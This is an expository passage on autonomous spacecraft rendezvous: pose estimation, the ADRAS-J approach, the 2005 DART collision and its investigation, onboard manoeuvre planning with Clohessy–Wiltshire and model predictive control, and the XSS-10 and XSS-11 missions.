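A single picture of a nearly symmetrical target may fit two opposite orientations equally well. A filter can reject a sudden flip between them, but if the first estimate was wrong, it will reject the correct ones that follow. *HAT* (Lopo, Dehban and Ventura, 2026) uses the target's tumbling motion to choose. Every few frames, the program proposes five or ten candidate poses. Between these frames, it measures how far the target has turned by tracking details from one image to the next. Each candidate's score is how well it matches the picture, plus the score of the best sequence of earlier candidates leading to it, minus 0.3 points for every degree by which the turn from the previous candidate differs from the measured turn. Because the program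 keeps a score for every candidate, it can use later pictures to correct an early mistake. In one example, the candidate that looked best was wrong by 161°, and the program used the motion to choose another that was wrong by 32°.

The benefit depends on how fast the target turns. With an existing program, PicoPose, supplying the candidates, the method cut the average orientation error on images of a small cube-shaped satellite from 70° to 22°. In a set where the target turned by about 4° between frames, the error rose from 94° to 104°. At that speed the program tended to underestimate the turn, so the motion no longer helped to pick the right candidate. Large errors were also more common at long range. When another program, MegaPose, proposed the poses, 2 per cent of the top candidates were wrong by more than 90° with the target within 7 m, compared with 34 per cent at long range (11 to 13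 m in this test). The program ran at up to about 7 frames a second on a set of synthetic spacecraft images, but on a data-centre processor far more powerful than anything a small chaser carries.

**Unknown shapes.** Lopo and colleagues' method needs no training on the target, which would save a mission months of preparation, but it does need an accurate 3D model, including the target's size. EagerNet can work with an approximate model. Church and Nikolian need exact keypoints and have tested only one satellite. None of these methods can start with an object of unknown shape. A chaser could inspect such an object first and build a model from the pictures, much as seven teams did in 2019 when the organisers withheld the model of Tango. But those teams had the correct pose for every image they used, whereas a chaser would have to work out the shape and the poses together.

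All the errors in the table were measured on photographs of a laboratory model, whose surfaces differ from those of the real satellite. Park and D'Amico also tested SPNv3 on images from the PRISMA mission, but they had only 25 labelled ones. Laboratory tests can show that a method copes with harsh light, but its failure rate in orbit remains largely unknown.

### ADRAS-J's approach to a rocket stage

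In February 2024, the Japanese company Astroscale launched ADRAS-J, a chaser that has since flown close to a real piece of debris to inspect it. The target is the upper stage of an H-IIA rocket, about 11 m long and 4 m across, which has been in orbit since 2009. It has no navigation markers and sends no position data.

According to Astroscale, ADRAS-J began its approach using its own GPS position and ground observations of the stage. It then detected the stage with its cameras and navigated using only the direction to it. Closer in, it used an infrared camera and lidar, and determined the stage's pose by matching sensor data to a model of its shape. In May it reached a point about 50 m away.

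ADRAS-J's onboard software aborted its first attempt to fly around the stage, in June, after detecting a problem with the spacecraft's attitude. ADRAS-J withdrew to a safe distance and completed its fly-arounds in July. On 30 November it made its closest approach, to about 15 m, and held its position there until a fault in controlling its orientation relative to the stage triggered a second automatic abort, after which it again backed away safely.

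The flight is good evidence that a chaser can navigate to an uncooperative object using its own measurements, at least when engineers know the object's shape beforehand. It is weaker evidence for navigating with a single camera and a neural network, because ADRAS-J had lidar for the closest part of the approach.

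## How a navigation error made DART hit its target

In April 2005, NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft collided with its target. The target was much easier to approach than ADRAS-J's rocket stage. It had a working GPS receiver and reflectors made for DART's type of sensor, and it did not manoeuvre. The mission is unrelated to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, also called DART, which NASA deliberately crashed into an asteroid in 2022. Most public knowledge of the 2005 failure comes from NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, a ten-page summary released in May 2006.

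### The plan

Orbital Sciences Corporation built DART for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The 363 kg spacecraft was 1.8 m long. Its rear part was the fourth stage of the company's Pegasus rocket, with hydrazine thrusters for the large burns. The front part carried the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor and 16 small compressed-nitrogen thrusters for use near the target. The figures in NASA's press kit, *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology* (2005), imply that the nitrogen could supply a total delta-v of about 40 m/s, and DART needed some of the nitrogen for turning.

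The target, MUBLCOM, was a 48 kg experimental communications satellite that Orbital Sciences had launched in 1999 for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It had finished its own mission and was still in good condition, about 750 km up. Howard and Bryan's *DART AVGS Performance* reports that NASA had only ten weeks to add reflectors before the satellite shipped for launch, about two years before Orbital Sciences proposed DART.

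DART was to compare its own GPS data with MUBLCOM's until it was close enough for the video sensor to take over. The press kit lists 49 steps, of which these are the main ones:

| Planned time after launch | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 7 h 29 min | Enter an orbit about 7.5 km below MUBLCOM's |
| 8 h 47 min | Hold 3 km behind MUBLCOM |
| 10 h 08 min | Hold 1 km behind, then start moving in |
| 11 h 05 min | Search for the reflectors from 200 m |
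| 11 h 24 min | Hold at 15 m for 90 minutes |
| 13 h 04 min | Approach to 5 m, withdraw and repeat |
| 14 h 21 min | Practise a collision-avoidance manoeuvre |
| 14 h 35 min | Back away until the sensor loses the reflectors |
| 15 h 50 min | Hold 150 m below MUBLCOM |
| 16 h 44 min | Circle round to 1 km behind and repeat some of the tests |
| 20 h 22 min | Burn into a lower orbit for retirement |

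DART could send telemetry to ground stations in Alaska, Norway and Antarctica, but it could not receive commands. According to NASA, this suited a demonstration of autonomy.

The press kit describes DART's mission manager as a replacement for the people who would normally direct the flight. It ranks such software as scripted, automated or autonomous, and classes DART's as automated, the middle level, able to skip or reorder steps and replan the mission. The investigators described the same software as mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands, carried over from the Pegasus rocket and unable to adapt to unexpected inputs. Their description deserves more weight because they had examined the code and the flight data, whereas the press kit was publicity written before launch. DART did make at least one decision in flight, when it abandoned the remaining steps because its propellant reading was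 too low.

### A reset every three minutes

DART completed the launch and rendezvous phases in about eight hours and arrived 40 km behind MUBLCOM, as planned. By then, people on the ground had noticed something irregular in its navigation. When it left that position to begin proximity operations, they saw that it was using far more propellant than expected and that the mission would probably end early, but they could not intervene.

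If DART's estimated and measured positions differed by more than a set limit, the navigation software discarded its estimate of position and velocity and started a new one from the primary GPS receiver. NASA's overview gives no cause for the first such disagreement. Resetting would have been a reasonable way to recover if the receiver had been accurate, but its velocity reading was always wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so every new estimate started with an error of that size.

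If nothing corrects it, an error of 0.6 m/s grows in three minutes to

0.6 m/s × 180 s = 108 m

and over a whole orbit it grows to almost 11 km, by the drift rule for orbital motion.

Position readings should have stopped this growth, but the filter's gain (the weight it gives each reading) was too low, so the software relied too heavily on its own predictions. The disagreement reached the limit again before the readings could remove it.

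The public overview doesn't include the actual gain and limit, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the software takes one accurate position reading per second, corrects only its position estimate, and resets when the error reaches 50 m. Each second, the false velocity adds 0.6 m of error and the filter removes a fraction of the accumulated error. With a gain of 0.1, the error stops growing at 6 m, because the filter is then removing 0.6 m per second, and the software doesn't reset. With a gain of 0.01, the error would level off at 60 m, but it passes 50 m after about three minutes, so the software resets and the false velocity returns. A real filter also corrects the velocity, but slowly if the gain is low.

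DART repeated this cycle about every three minutes throughout the mission, roughly 200 times in all. Its design requirements allowed for a velocity error of up to 2 m/s in either direction, more than three times the actual error.

After each reset, the thrusters fired to correct a drift that did not exist, then fired again to undo the result. If every cycle had taken the full 0.6 m/s twice, DART would have used 24 m/s per hour and emptied its nitrogen tank in under two hours. It actually used about 70 per cent of the gas in roughly three hours of proximity operations, which was still too much for a plan with more than nine hours to go. The guidance method made the problem worse because it corrected the path continually and so responded to each false estimate. According to NASA, a method with a few separate correction burns would have worked better.

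The software that tracked DART's nitrogen supply also overestimated how fast the spacecraft was using the gas, and declared the supply at its lower limit when about 30 per cent was left. The investigators calculated that the remaining gas would have kept the mission going for some minutes, but not long enough to complete its objectives.

### Why testing did not reveal the problem

Howard and Bryan describe a test before launch in which engineers rehearsed the approach with the flight sensor connected to a DART flight computer. An overhead robot moved a mock-up of MUBLCOM in response to the computer's thruster commands. All the rendezvous and proximity operations worked, including collision-avoidance manoeuvres and recovery from sensor dropouts.

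NASA traces the difference between those tests and the flight largely to two changes in the software. One made the reset logic take its velocity from the GPS receiver. Nothing else in the navigation software used that reading directly, and most of the team didn't know that the reset logic did, so the people testing the receiver saw no need to fix the known bug that caused its velocity error. The simulated receiver had no velocity error, so a reset in simulation gave the software a good starting point.

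Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, also blamed poor communication with the receiver's British maker, Surrey Satellite Technology. According to SpaceNews (2006), he said US export rules made it hard for Orbital Sciences to talk freely with Surrey. The overview refers to "perceived restrictions", which leaves open whether the rules prohibited the conversations the engineers needed. It recommends that project managers check with export officials.

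The other change was to the gain. After most of the tests with real hardware, the team discovered that the simulation's mathematics lacked a unit conversion. They corrected it, then lowered the gain to improve the simulated performance near the target. Launch was close, and they never adequately tested the new setting with the flight hardware and software. Investigators later found from pre-flight test data that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

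The tests were therefore good evidence that the sensor worked, but much weaker evidence about the navigation software, because the simulated receiver performed better than the real one and the gain changed after the tests. Croomes told reporters that the mission "almost worked", and that removing any one of several errors would have prevented the failure.

### The missed waypoint

DART moved in from 1 km behind MUBLCOM with its navigation still resetting. Its video sensor was in "spot" mode, which reported only the direction of bright spots. Full tracking would also have supplied MUBLCOM's distance and orientation. The press kit's text puts the first search for the reflectors at 300 m, but its timeline puts it at 200 m. Howard and Bryan report that engineers altered the guidance software and the mission sequence because the sensor had failed to track a mock-up at 300 m in any configuration,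 which is probably why the two distances differ.

To trigger the switch to full tracking, DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere with a radius of only 6.3 m, centred 200 m behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 m, so the software left the sensor in spot mode and DART kept going.

A rule that switched modes at any distance below 200 m would have triggered at some point even with the faulty data, because DART estimated its distance at impact as 130 m. The switch might still not have saved the mission, because the sensor needed a rough distance to find the reflector pattern. Howard and Bryan's team tested the sensor with distances up to 20 per cent too long or too short, and DART's error near the end was much larger.

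Meanwhile, the sensor's measurements of the direction to MUBLCOM became increasingly accurate. The guidance system used them to line DART up with MUBLCOM, but it had no good measurement of the distance between them. If the aim had been worse, DART might have drifted past MUBLCOM instead of hitting it.

The collision-avoidance software activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact. At the final closing speed of 1.5 m/s, DART would have been about 125 m away at that moment. Even at its full launch mass, two of its nitrogen thrusters could have stopped it in about 76 seconds and 57 m, so it had enough time and distance to stop. But collision avoidance used the same position and velocity estimates as guidance. When DART hit MUBLCOM, its navigation software estimated that DART was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s, which gave no reason to brake.

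The estimated closing speed was therefore wrong by 1.8 m/s, three times the receiver's error. The public overview doesn't break down this error, but DART was also closing much faster than planned, evidently because its thrusters had responded to false estimates. It was supposed to cover the 800 m between the 1 km and 200 m points in 52 minutes, an average of 0.26 m/s.

The *Debris Cloud Catalog*, by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, puts the collision at 04:18 UTC on 16 April. That was just under 11 hours after launch and about ten minutes before DART was due to reach the 200 m point on the press kit's timetable. DART began its retirement manoeuvres 3 minutes and 49 seconds after the impact, when its software determined that the nitrogen was nearly gone, and completed them as planned. MUBLCOM's systems restarted automatically and the satellite returned to operation.

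### How NASA learned of the collision

NASA's first account was that DART had come within about 100 m of MUBLCOM, detected that it was out of propellant, and backed away. The 100 m figure may well have come from DART's own navigation data, which had the same error. Berger's *Fender Bender* (2005) describes how this account changed. Controllers at Orbital Sciences noticed that MUBLCOM was in a slightly higher orbit than before the encounter, and officials at Marshall heard about this late on 20 April, more than four days after the impact. US Air Force tracking confirmed the higher orbit. NASA had received only limited telemetry during the mission, but a closer review of the flight data then confirmed that the two spacecraft had touched. The agency announced the collision on 22 April, a day after the president of Orbital Sciences had told financial analysts that DART had "perhaps even touched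 the target".

Flight International reports that MUBLCOM's orbit changed by between 5.5 and 9.5 km, which can be checked against the closing speed. At MUBLCOM's altitude, a forward push of 1 m/s raises the opposite side of the orbit by about 3.8 km. If the reported figures refer to that side, MUBLCOM gained between 1.4 and 2.5 m/s. Given the masses of the two spacecraft, a collision at 1.5 m/s would add about 1.3 m/s to MUBLCOM's speed if they stuck together, and about 2.6 m/s if they bounced apart without losing energy. The gain calculated from the orbit change falls between these limits.

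Because of the delay, controllers watching live telemetry in the last minute would probably have seen DART retreating from its target and had little reason to order an abort. But they had noticed the navigation problem before proximity operations began and the excess propellant use soon afterwards. Either would have justified ordering DART to stop at the 3 km or 1 km hold point, if it had carried a command receiver. The evidence against leaving out the receiver is therefore strong, although it depends on controllers acting on early warnings rather than spotting the collision itself.

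Arms Control Wonk's *DART Mishap Report* (2006) quotes Michael Katz-Hyman, who saw a wider risk in the delay. He argued that it may take days or months to learn what happened after a failure in orbit, and that this could cause an international incident if the two satellites belonged to different countries. Here the facts were easier to establish because both satellites were American and the same company had built them.

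### The investigation

NASA classed the failure as a Type A mishap, the category that requires its most detailed investigation. Croomes, the deputy manager of Marshall's test laboratory, led the investigation board, which worked for four and a half months and cost about $1 million. The board had no wreckage to examine, so it relied on telemetry, hardware tests and simulations.

DART fully or partly met 11 of its 27 objectives. It met none of the 14 for proximity operations, which were the purpose of the mission. It also failed to meet two of the 13 objectives for the other phases, although the overview calls those phases "completely successful".

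The investigators traced many of the technical errors to how NASA had bought the mission. Orbital Sciences proposed DART in 2001 as a $47 million demonstration for which a high risk was acceptable. NASA paid for the data, set broad requirements, and left most design decisions to the company. DART continued after two of its parent programmes ended, and became the first flight demonstration for the plan to return people to the Moon. Its cost rose to $110 million. Astronomy's *DART mission ends early* attributes $15 million of overspending to launch delays and extra engineering tests, and Croomes said part of the increase came from an accounting change that added NASA staff salaries. NASA's tolerance for failure fell as the mission became more prominent, but the spacecraft still had no backup for many possible faults.

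Inexperience made the problems harder to catch. The design team rejected some of its expert advisers' recommendations because following them seemed risky. NASA's own oversight team didn't examine raw test data or run independent tests on some of the components, because project managers had put that work outside its remit. Orbital Sciences' internal reviews missed the undersized sphere. Studies of possible faults had covered a navigation component that stopped working, but not one that kept working and gave slightly wrong readings, as the GPS receiver did.

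The board's most direct technical recommendation was that future rendezvous spacecraft should use equipment completely independent of their main navigation sensors to detect an impending collision. On DART, a separate distance measurement could have shown that MUBLCOM was getting closer. The board also wanted engineers to check simulations as rigorously as flight software, and to prevent unused values in the code from affecting a flight.

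The board wanted NASA to use this type of contract only for the first concept of a complex, high-priority mission, and to control the detailed specifications after that. The headquarters directorate for exploration disagreed, replying that the arrangement was still suitable for flight experiments, given proper peer review and management. A closer specification might have produced a better waypoint rule, but it is less clear that it would have prevented the untested gain change, a lapse in discipline that could happen under any contract. NASA's safety office put more emphasis on that kind of lapse, and in its own letter described the mishap as a failure to follow existing engineering standards. It also complained that the board's recommendations did too little about reusing old rocket software.

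### The withheld report

The board finished its report in 2005. By December, the Defense Department was reviewing it for classified material, according to unnamed sources cited in *DART Mishap Report MIA?* (Cowing, 2005). In April 2006, NASA said it wouldn't publish the report, according to *DART Mission Mishap Report Won't be Released, NASA Says* (Associated Press, 2006). The agency considered the report unclassified but sensitive because it contained information that US export rules restricted. The public got the ten-page overview instead of the full report of about 70 pages.

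Croomes said that the overview left out technical details of the navigation system. Without them, other engineers cannot use the overview to compare their filters with DART's or to work out what set off the first reset. Arms Control Wonk asked why NASA couldn't publish the report with the sensitive parts removed. NASA had done so after the loss of the X-43A, an experimental hypersonic aircraft, in 2001, although it withheld 37 of that report's 62 pages.

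NASA Watch later found what appeared to be the full DART report, or at least a document much longer than the overview, on the website of NASA's Engineering and Safety Center. Sources in NASA's public affairs office told NASA Watch that the document contained no export-controlled material. Either NASA had removed the sensitive parts by then, or it could have published much more in 2006.

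## Planning manoeuvres onboard: XSS-10, XSS-11 and later planners

To plan the few separate burns that NASA would have preferred for DART, software needs the chaser's current position and velocity, a destination and an arrival time. It then calculates one burn to start the trip and another to stop on arrival.

### The two-burn transfer

With the thrusters off, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations have an exact solution. If s stands for sin nt and c for cos nt, the chaser's position in the orbital plane t seconds after a burn is

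x = (4 − 3c)x₀ + (s/n)ẋ₀ + (2/n)(1 − c)ẏ₀

y = y₀ + 6(s − nt)x₀ − (2/n)(1 − c)ẋ₀ + (1/n)(4s − 3nt)ẏ₀

The destination's coordinates go on the left-hand side of the equations, and the arrival time fixes s and c. This leaves two linear equations to solve for ẋ₀ and ẏ₀, the velocities just after the first burn. The first burn supplies the difference between these velocities and the chaser's current ones. Differentiating the solution gives the velocity on arrival, which the second burn cancels. Cross-track motion has its own, simpler equation, z = cz₀ + (s/n)ż₀.

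Suppose a chaser is waiting 1 km behind its target on the same 95-minute orbit and has to be 100 m behind it a quarter of an orbit later, in 1,425 seconds. Then s is 1, c is 0 and 1/n is 907 seconds, so the equations become

0 = 907ẋ₀ + 1,814ẏ₀

−100 = −1,000 − 1,814ẋ₀ − 646ẏ₀

The first equation gives ẋ₀ = −2ẏ₀. Substituting that into the second gives ẏ₀ = 0.30 m/s and ẋ₀ = −0.60 m/s, so the chaser must burn forwards and downwards, with the downward component twice as large. It drops 227 m below the target's orbit, then rises to the hold point, where it arrives moving forwards at 0.30 m/s and upwards at 0.60 m/s. A second burn of the same size stops it, bringing the total delta-v to 1.35 m/s.

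The same 900 m costs very different amounts at other speeds:

| Transfer time | First burn | Total delta-v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 min | 1.30 m/s forwards, 0.89 m/s down | 3.16 m/s |
| 23 min 45 s | 0.30 m/s forwards, 0.60 m/s down | 1.35 m/s |
| 47 min 30 s | 0.25 m/s down | 0.50 m/s |
| 95 min | 0.05 m/s backwards | 0.11 m/s |

*Fast Trajectory Optimization via Successive Convexification for Spacecraft Rendezvous with Integer Constraints* (2019) found the same trade-off in simulated approaches by an Apollo spacecraft lasting 150 to 450 seconds. The slowest approach used over 90 per cent less propellant than the Apollo design target.

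Errors have longer to grow during slow transfers, though. An error of 1 cm/s in the first burn puts the chaser only about 20 m off course after a quarter of an orbit, a small fraction of how far off it can be after a full orbit. The usual remedy is to solve the equations again partway through the transfer, which takes only a few dozen multiplications.

### Glideslope approaches

A two-burn transfer fixes where the chaser starts and finishes, but not the path in between. Close to the target that isn't good enough, because the chaser may have to stay in a narrow corridor in front of a docking port, and it should arrive slowly. A glideslope approach keeps it near a straight line and reduces its speed in step with the distance left:

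v = v_end + k(r − r_end)

Here r is the distance to the target, v is the closing speed, and k sets how quickly the speed falls. If the chaser starts 100 m behind the target at 0.5 m/s and must slow to 0.05 m/s by the time it is 5 m away, k is 0.45/95, or 0.0047 per second. The trip takes (1/k) ln(0.5/0.05), which is about eight minutes.

To follow the line, the software divides the eight minutes into equal intervals and calculates where the chaser should be at the end of each. It then solves the two-burn equations from each point to the next, combining the burn that ends one interval with the burn that starts the next. Between burns the chaser still follows a curve. With ten intervals, it dips about 30 cm below the line during the first, and with five it dips about 1 m.

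Speeding up and slowing down takes 1.0 m/s in this example, and holding the line against the upward drift takes another 0.2 m/s. A quarter-orbit transfer over the same 95 m would need 0.14 m/s, so the straight, slowing approach uses about eight times as much. Over so short a distance, that is usually acceptable. The method's main weakness is that its formula contains no limits, so other software has to detect when a hop needs more thrust than the engines have or would carry the chaser out of its corridor.

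### Model predictive control

Model predictive control includes the limits in the calculation. The software uses the latest position estimate and the equations of motion to predict the next few minutes. It searches for the series of thrusts that best meets its objective while satisfying every constraint, such as the maximum thrust or the edges of the corridor. The chaser carries out only the first thrust, and then the software plans again from a new estimate.

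In the debris-removal mission simulated by Maier and colleagues, the controller plans 40 minutes ahead in 20 steps for the far approach, and four minutes ahead in 24 steps for docking. Each step has three thrust components, so a docking plan has 72 unknowns, compared with two for an in-plane transfer. The computer must solve for the docking plan every ten seconds. To settle into a circling orbit, the controller plans a full orbit ahead in 92 steps, which gives 276 unknowns.

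Fuel use depends on what the software is set to minimise. Usually this is the sum of the squared distance from the destination and the squared thrust at every step. Because time spent away from the destination increases the sum, the controller moves the chaser quickly and uses propellant to resist drift that might have carried it in the right direction. When Maier and colleagues removed the distance term, fuel use fell by roughly 40 to 99 per cent, but the manoeuvres took longer.

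Once the controller penalises only thrust, its best plan is to do nothing, and the chaser need never arrive. Maier and colleagues therefore had to add a requirement to complete the approach, for example a rule that each plan must end at the docking port or within a set distance of the next hold point. They also minimised squared thrust instead of propellant use, because it is easier to compute, so even their fuel-saving controller doesn't find the plan that uses the least propellant.

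### XSS-10 and its planned course

The US Air Force Research Laboratory flew XSS-10, a 31 kg satellite much simpler than the other systems discussed here, in January 2003. Its target was the second stage of the Delta II rocket that had carried it and a GPS satellite into an 800 km orbit. Foust reports in *Spied satellites* that controllers ejected XSS-10 18 hours after launch and that it drifted about 200 m away before manoeuvring.

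eoPortal's *XSS (Experimental Spacecraft System)* (2012) sets out the course. XSS-10 was to visit four points around the stage and then an "extra credit" point. It stayed about 100 m from the stage at the first three. At the fourth it was to move in along the track to about 50 m. The whole inspection took place within two back-to-back ground station passes lasting 23.5 minutes, so that people could watch live video.

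The first station lost the signal for 3 minutes and 53 seconds, and with it all the video and telemetry from the fourth inspection, which was meant to be the closest. When the second station picked up XSS-10, the satellite was already 800 m away, heading for its last point. eoPortal therefore says only that it "apparently" made the 50 m approach. Later accounts, including Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024), state as fact that XSS-10 closed to within 50 m. The laboratory's own abstract, *XSS-10 Micro-Satellite Flight Demonstration Program*, gives 100 m, which is the figure the telemetry supports. The programme's main lesson was that such a satellite should record its own data and carry an independent means of measuring its performance.

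*XSS-10 Mission Results and Lessons Learned* (Davis and Melanson, 2005) calls the operations "semi-autonomous" and describes a satellite navigating by itself on a preplanned course to preplanned positions. People chose these points and their order before launch. The onboard software found the stage in the camera image, kept the satellite pointed at it and calculated the corrections needed to reach each point. XSS-10 therefore flew a script, in the sense used earlier, but it did so without help, including during the four minutes when nobody on the ground could see it.

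### XSS-11's planner and the people checking it

XSS-11 launched on 11 April 2005, four days before DART. Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts supplied the satellite's mission manager and all of its approach guidance and targeting routines, according to *Autonomous Approach Rendezvous and Docking Design*, a summary of a talk on XSS-11 and Orbital Express. Orbital Express also used a Draper mission manager.

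To bring XSS-11's orbit into line with a target's, the onboard software simulated the trajectory repeatedly, adjusting the timing and direction of up to a dozen burns. Once XSS-11 was close, a planner scheduled the coming events, tracked resources and compensated for changes. According to eoPortal, the same routines could also hold the satellite in place, move it to a new position or put it into a closed loop around an object, at distances down to 100 m. The software ran on a radiation-hardened PowerPC 750 processor making its first flight. A scanning laser could detect an object of one square metre up to 4 km away, and the target needed no reflectors or radio.

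The Air Force was cautious about letting the onboard planner fly the spacecraft. In *Minotaur rocket launches U.S. military spacecraft* (Ray, 2005), programme manager Harold Baker said the planner would at first have to stop at "many, many ground decision points". Controllers would compare its plans with those from their own tools and remove the stops as they gained confidence. By July, Baker said in *Military Micro-Sat Explores Space Inspection, Servicing Technologies* that he hoped to remove them all by the end of the mission, which he called "icing on the cake".

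According to NBC News Clone's *Air Force microsatellite passes key first tests*, engineers on the ground made each course correction while the planner ran in the background. The article is a rewritten copy of a September 2005 news report, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Baker's plan. If it is right, people flew the first approaches and the planner produced answers for them to check. The Air Force later halved the flight team from 30 to 15, which suggests that the satellite needed less attention but doesn't show which decisions had moved onboard. Kirtland Air Force Base's fact sheet *XSS-11 Micro Satellite* (2011) refers to "autonomously conducted" operations but doesn't give the number of stops that remained.

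### Three rendezvous or seventy-five

XSS-11's first target was the upper stage of its own Minotaur rocket. The satellite made its first approach in late July 2005, to about 1.6 km, and had made several more by September, the closest to 500 m.

Published counts of XSS-11's rendezvous differ by a factor of about twenty. Coppinger, in Flight International, credits it with "more than 75 successful autonomous rendezvous" at distances between 1.5 km and 500 m. The laboratory's own announcement, which survives in SpaceNews as *Space Vehicles Directorate's Experimental Satellite System-11 performs several rendezvous and proximity operations*, lists three to four rendezvous at those distances and, separately, more than 75 natural-motion circumnavigations. Kleiman (2005), in a shorter Air Force version dated 3 November, *Cutting edge micro-satellite achieves milestones*, mentions the 75 circumnavigations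 but doesn't count the rendezvous. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force satellite practices automated docking* (2005) reports three rendezvous, but its headline is wrong because XSS-11 never docked with anything.

The larger number was already in the November announcement, so it is not a later total. Coppinger's article, which shares several other details with that announcement, seems to have merged the two figures. A natural-motion circumnavigation is one unpowered circuit of the closed ellipse. Each circuit took XSS-11 about 102 minutes, so 75 circuits took less than five and a half days of coasting. They show good navigation and a well-aimed entry into the ellipse, but they were not 75 separate approaches. The word "autonomous" is also Coppinger's, and the laboratory was still promising more autonomy later in the mission.

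### The other objects

Baker's plan in April 2005 covered six or seven dead or inactive American objects, including several rocket stages and two or three satellites, one of which he believed was an old weather satellite. In about October, controllers were considering a Thor rocket stage, but Baker said they would probably skip it and wait for another, according to *Air Force Satellite Shows Off Rendezvous Skills*. XSS-11 had used only about a tenth of its fuel by then, so a lack of fuel was not the obstacle.

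It is not publicly known whether XSS-11 reached any of the other objects it was meant to approach. eoPortal found no reports of other visits, although the satellite was still working in late 2006. The 2011 fact sheet, written after XSS-11 had stopped operating, names only the Minotaur stage as an object it visited. The sheet still says that XSS-11 "will" manoeuvre near several other objects, evidently because someone reused the 2005 text.

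Secure World Foundation, a group that studies space policy, quotes that leftover sentence with the verb changed to the past tense, which makes it look like evidence. The foundation also lists further close approaches to American objects in a table. The table is less reliable than the foundation's own warning, in its text, that nobody can verify these visits, or rule out visits to foreign satellites, because the US military has never published XSS-11's positions.

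The Air Force disclosed the distances to the Minotaur stage, the $82 million cost, the size of the flight team and some pictures, but not where the satellite went afterwards. *Popular Science* got one of the pictures through a Freedom of Information request, according to *XSS-11 Images Minotaur Upper Stage* (Lewis, 2005).

### Inspection satellite or anti-satellite experiment

The laboratory presented XSS-11 as a step towards inspecting, repairing and resupplying satellites. Baker told Ray it was "a demonstration of autonomy technology, not weapons", and Colonel Richard White, whose unit helped to operate it, said it had nothing on board that could eject and "no battering ram". Baker repeatedly said that hitting an object would mean failure. The flight plan was consistent with this, since most of the work went into designing paths that would miss the target even if the thrusters stopped.

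Heyman (2005), in *Lockheed Martin XSS-11*, calls the mission "essentially an anti-satellite experiment" but offers no evidence. The programme's history supports the claim better. Hitchens and Lewis (2003), in *Arms Race in Space*, cite a 1999 Air Force study whose strongest recommendation was to deploy satellites based on XSS-10 to "intercept, image and, if needed, take action against a target satellite". They also found that the 2004 budget request listed "counterspace" capabilities (action against enemy space systems) among the possible uses of its microsatellite work. Lewis (2005), in *XSS-11 Launch Today, Monday, 11 April 2005*, adds that XSS was a renamed weapons programme, Clementine II, and that early briefings described XSS-11 releasing an object in orbit. Lewis didn't know whether that plan had survived, and noted that the Air Force had said XSS-11 carried no microsatellite payloads.

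Both sides can be right, because they were partly answering different questions. White was describing the hardware on one satellite, while Hitchens and Lewis were describing what Air Force planners wanted the technology for. Software that can plan a dozen burns and circle a dead, uncooperative rocket stage could do the same around a foreign satellite without being changed.

An unnamed expert in the 2005 news report objected that a weapon has to be quick, and that approaching a satellite over weeks is a poor way to destroy it. This objection counts against XSS-11 as a prototype of a fast interceptor, but much less against it as a prototype of a satellite meant to wait near a target, and even less against using such a craft for spying. Defence officials in the same report were openly interested in using one to pick up narrow radio or laser beams near a foreign satellite.

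More recent reviews take a position between the two readings. The 2024 Secure World Foundation paper found no strong evidence linking XSS-11 or similar American missions to anti-satellite testing. In the foundation's *US Co-Orbital Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*, Brett (2026) treats XSS-11 as one of several "dual-use building blocks" and contrasts it with Delta 180, a 1986 experiment that ended in a deliberate collision and is the only known American test of an intercept from orbit. On this evidence, "anti-satellite experiment" overstates what XSS-11 is known to have done, but the Air Force also had reasons for wanting it beyond "inspection and servicing".

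### Planners built for flight computers

XSS-11 had time to compute a plan because hours might pass between burns. Near the target, model predictive control needs a new plan every few seconds, and a late one may be useless. The plan must also be computed on a radiation-hardened processor, which is much slower than those used on the ground. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) attributes the long absence of older optimisation methods from space missions to these constraints, since some methods needed too much computation and others could not guarantee an answer.

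Much of the recent work therefore makes the problem convex. A convex problem has no suboptimal local minimum where a search can get stuck, and engineers can calculate the maximum number of steps the solver will need before launch. The corridor and the thrust limit fit this form easily, but a volume the chaser must avoid does not, because the chaser can pass on either side of it. Planners replace such a volume with simpler boundaries or solve a series of convex approximations.

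Thrusters cause a similar difficulty. A valve can't open for less than a certain time, so at each step a thruster is either off or delivers at least its smallest pulse. With six thrusters and 24 steps, there are 144 yes-or-no choices, far too many to try every combination. *Convex MPC and Thrust Allocation with Deadband for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2024) presents two faster methods that find approximate answers. *Geometric Conditions for Lossless Convexification in Linear Optimal Control with Discrete-Valued Inputs* (2025) identifies conditions under which solving a convex problem gives the exact answer. In 1,000 simulated starts, its solver planned 400 seconds of flight in 0.083 seconds on average and always in under a second. NASA's guideline for landing guidance is an update every three seconds, preferably every second. A slower flight processor would reduce that margin.

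Another approach is to do the heavy calculations early. Explicit model predictive control solves the problem before launch for every situation in a chosen range and stores the resulting formulas, so the onboard computer only has to look up the right one. *Rapid nonlinear convex guidance using a monomial method* (2024) does not fix when these calculations run, so they can be done while the guidance computer has little else to do.

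The computer can also stop the solver before it finishes. An unfinished plan is tolerable because another replaces it moments later. In *Time-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking*, Behrendt, Hale and colleagues (2025) gave the solver a fixed number of attempts to improve each plan, then used the result. They planned position and orientation together, which is a harder, nonconvex problem. In *Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous and Proximity Operations with Time-Constrained Sub-Optimal Model Predictive Control*, Behrendt, Soderlund and colleagues (2022) had tested an earlier version on an ordinary computer and shown that the solver could skip more than 90 per cent of the work without much harm to control. The 2025 test ran on a processor made for satellites, from 200 simulated starting positions. The chaser still docked, though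 it used more energy than with a fully solved plan.

Kruger and colleagues' software plans burns for long-range flight and for holding position with closed-form solutions closely related to the two-burn solution. It uses numerical optimisation only for close approaches that need centimetre accuracy. Ground controllers can send the goals while the onboard software calculates and revises the burns.

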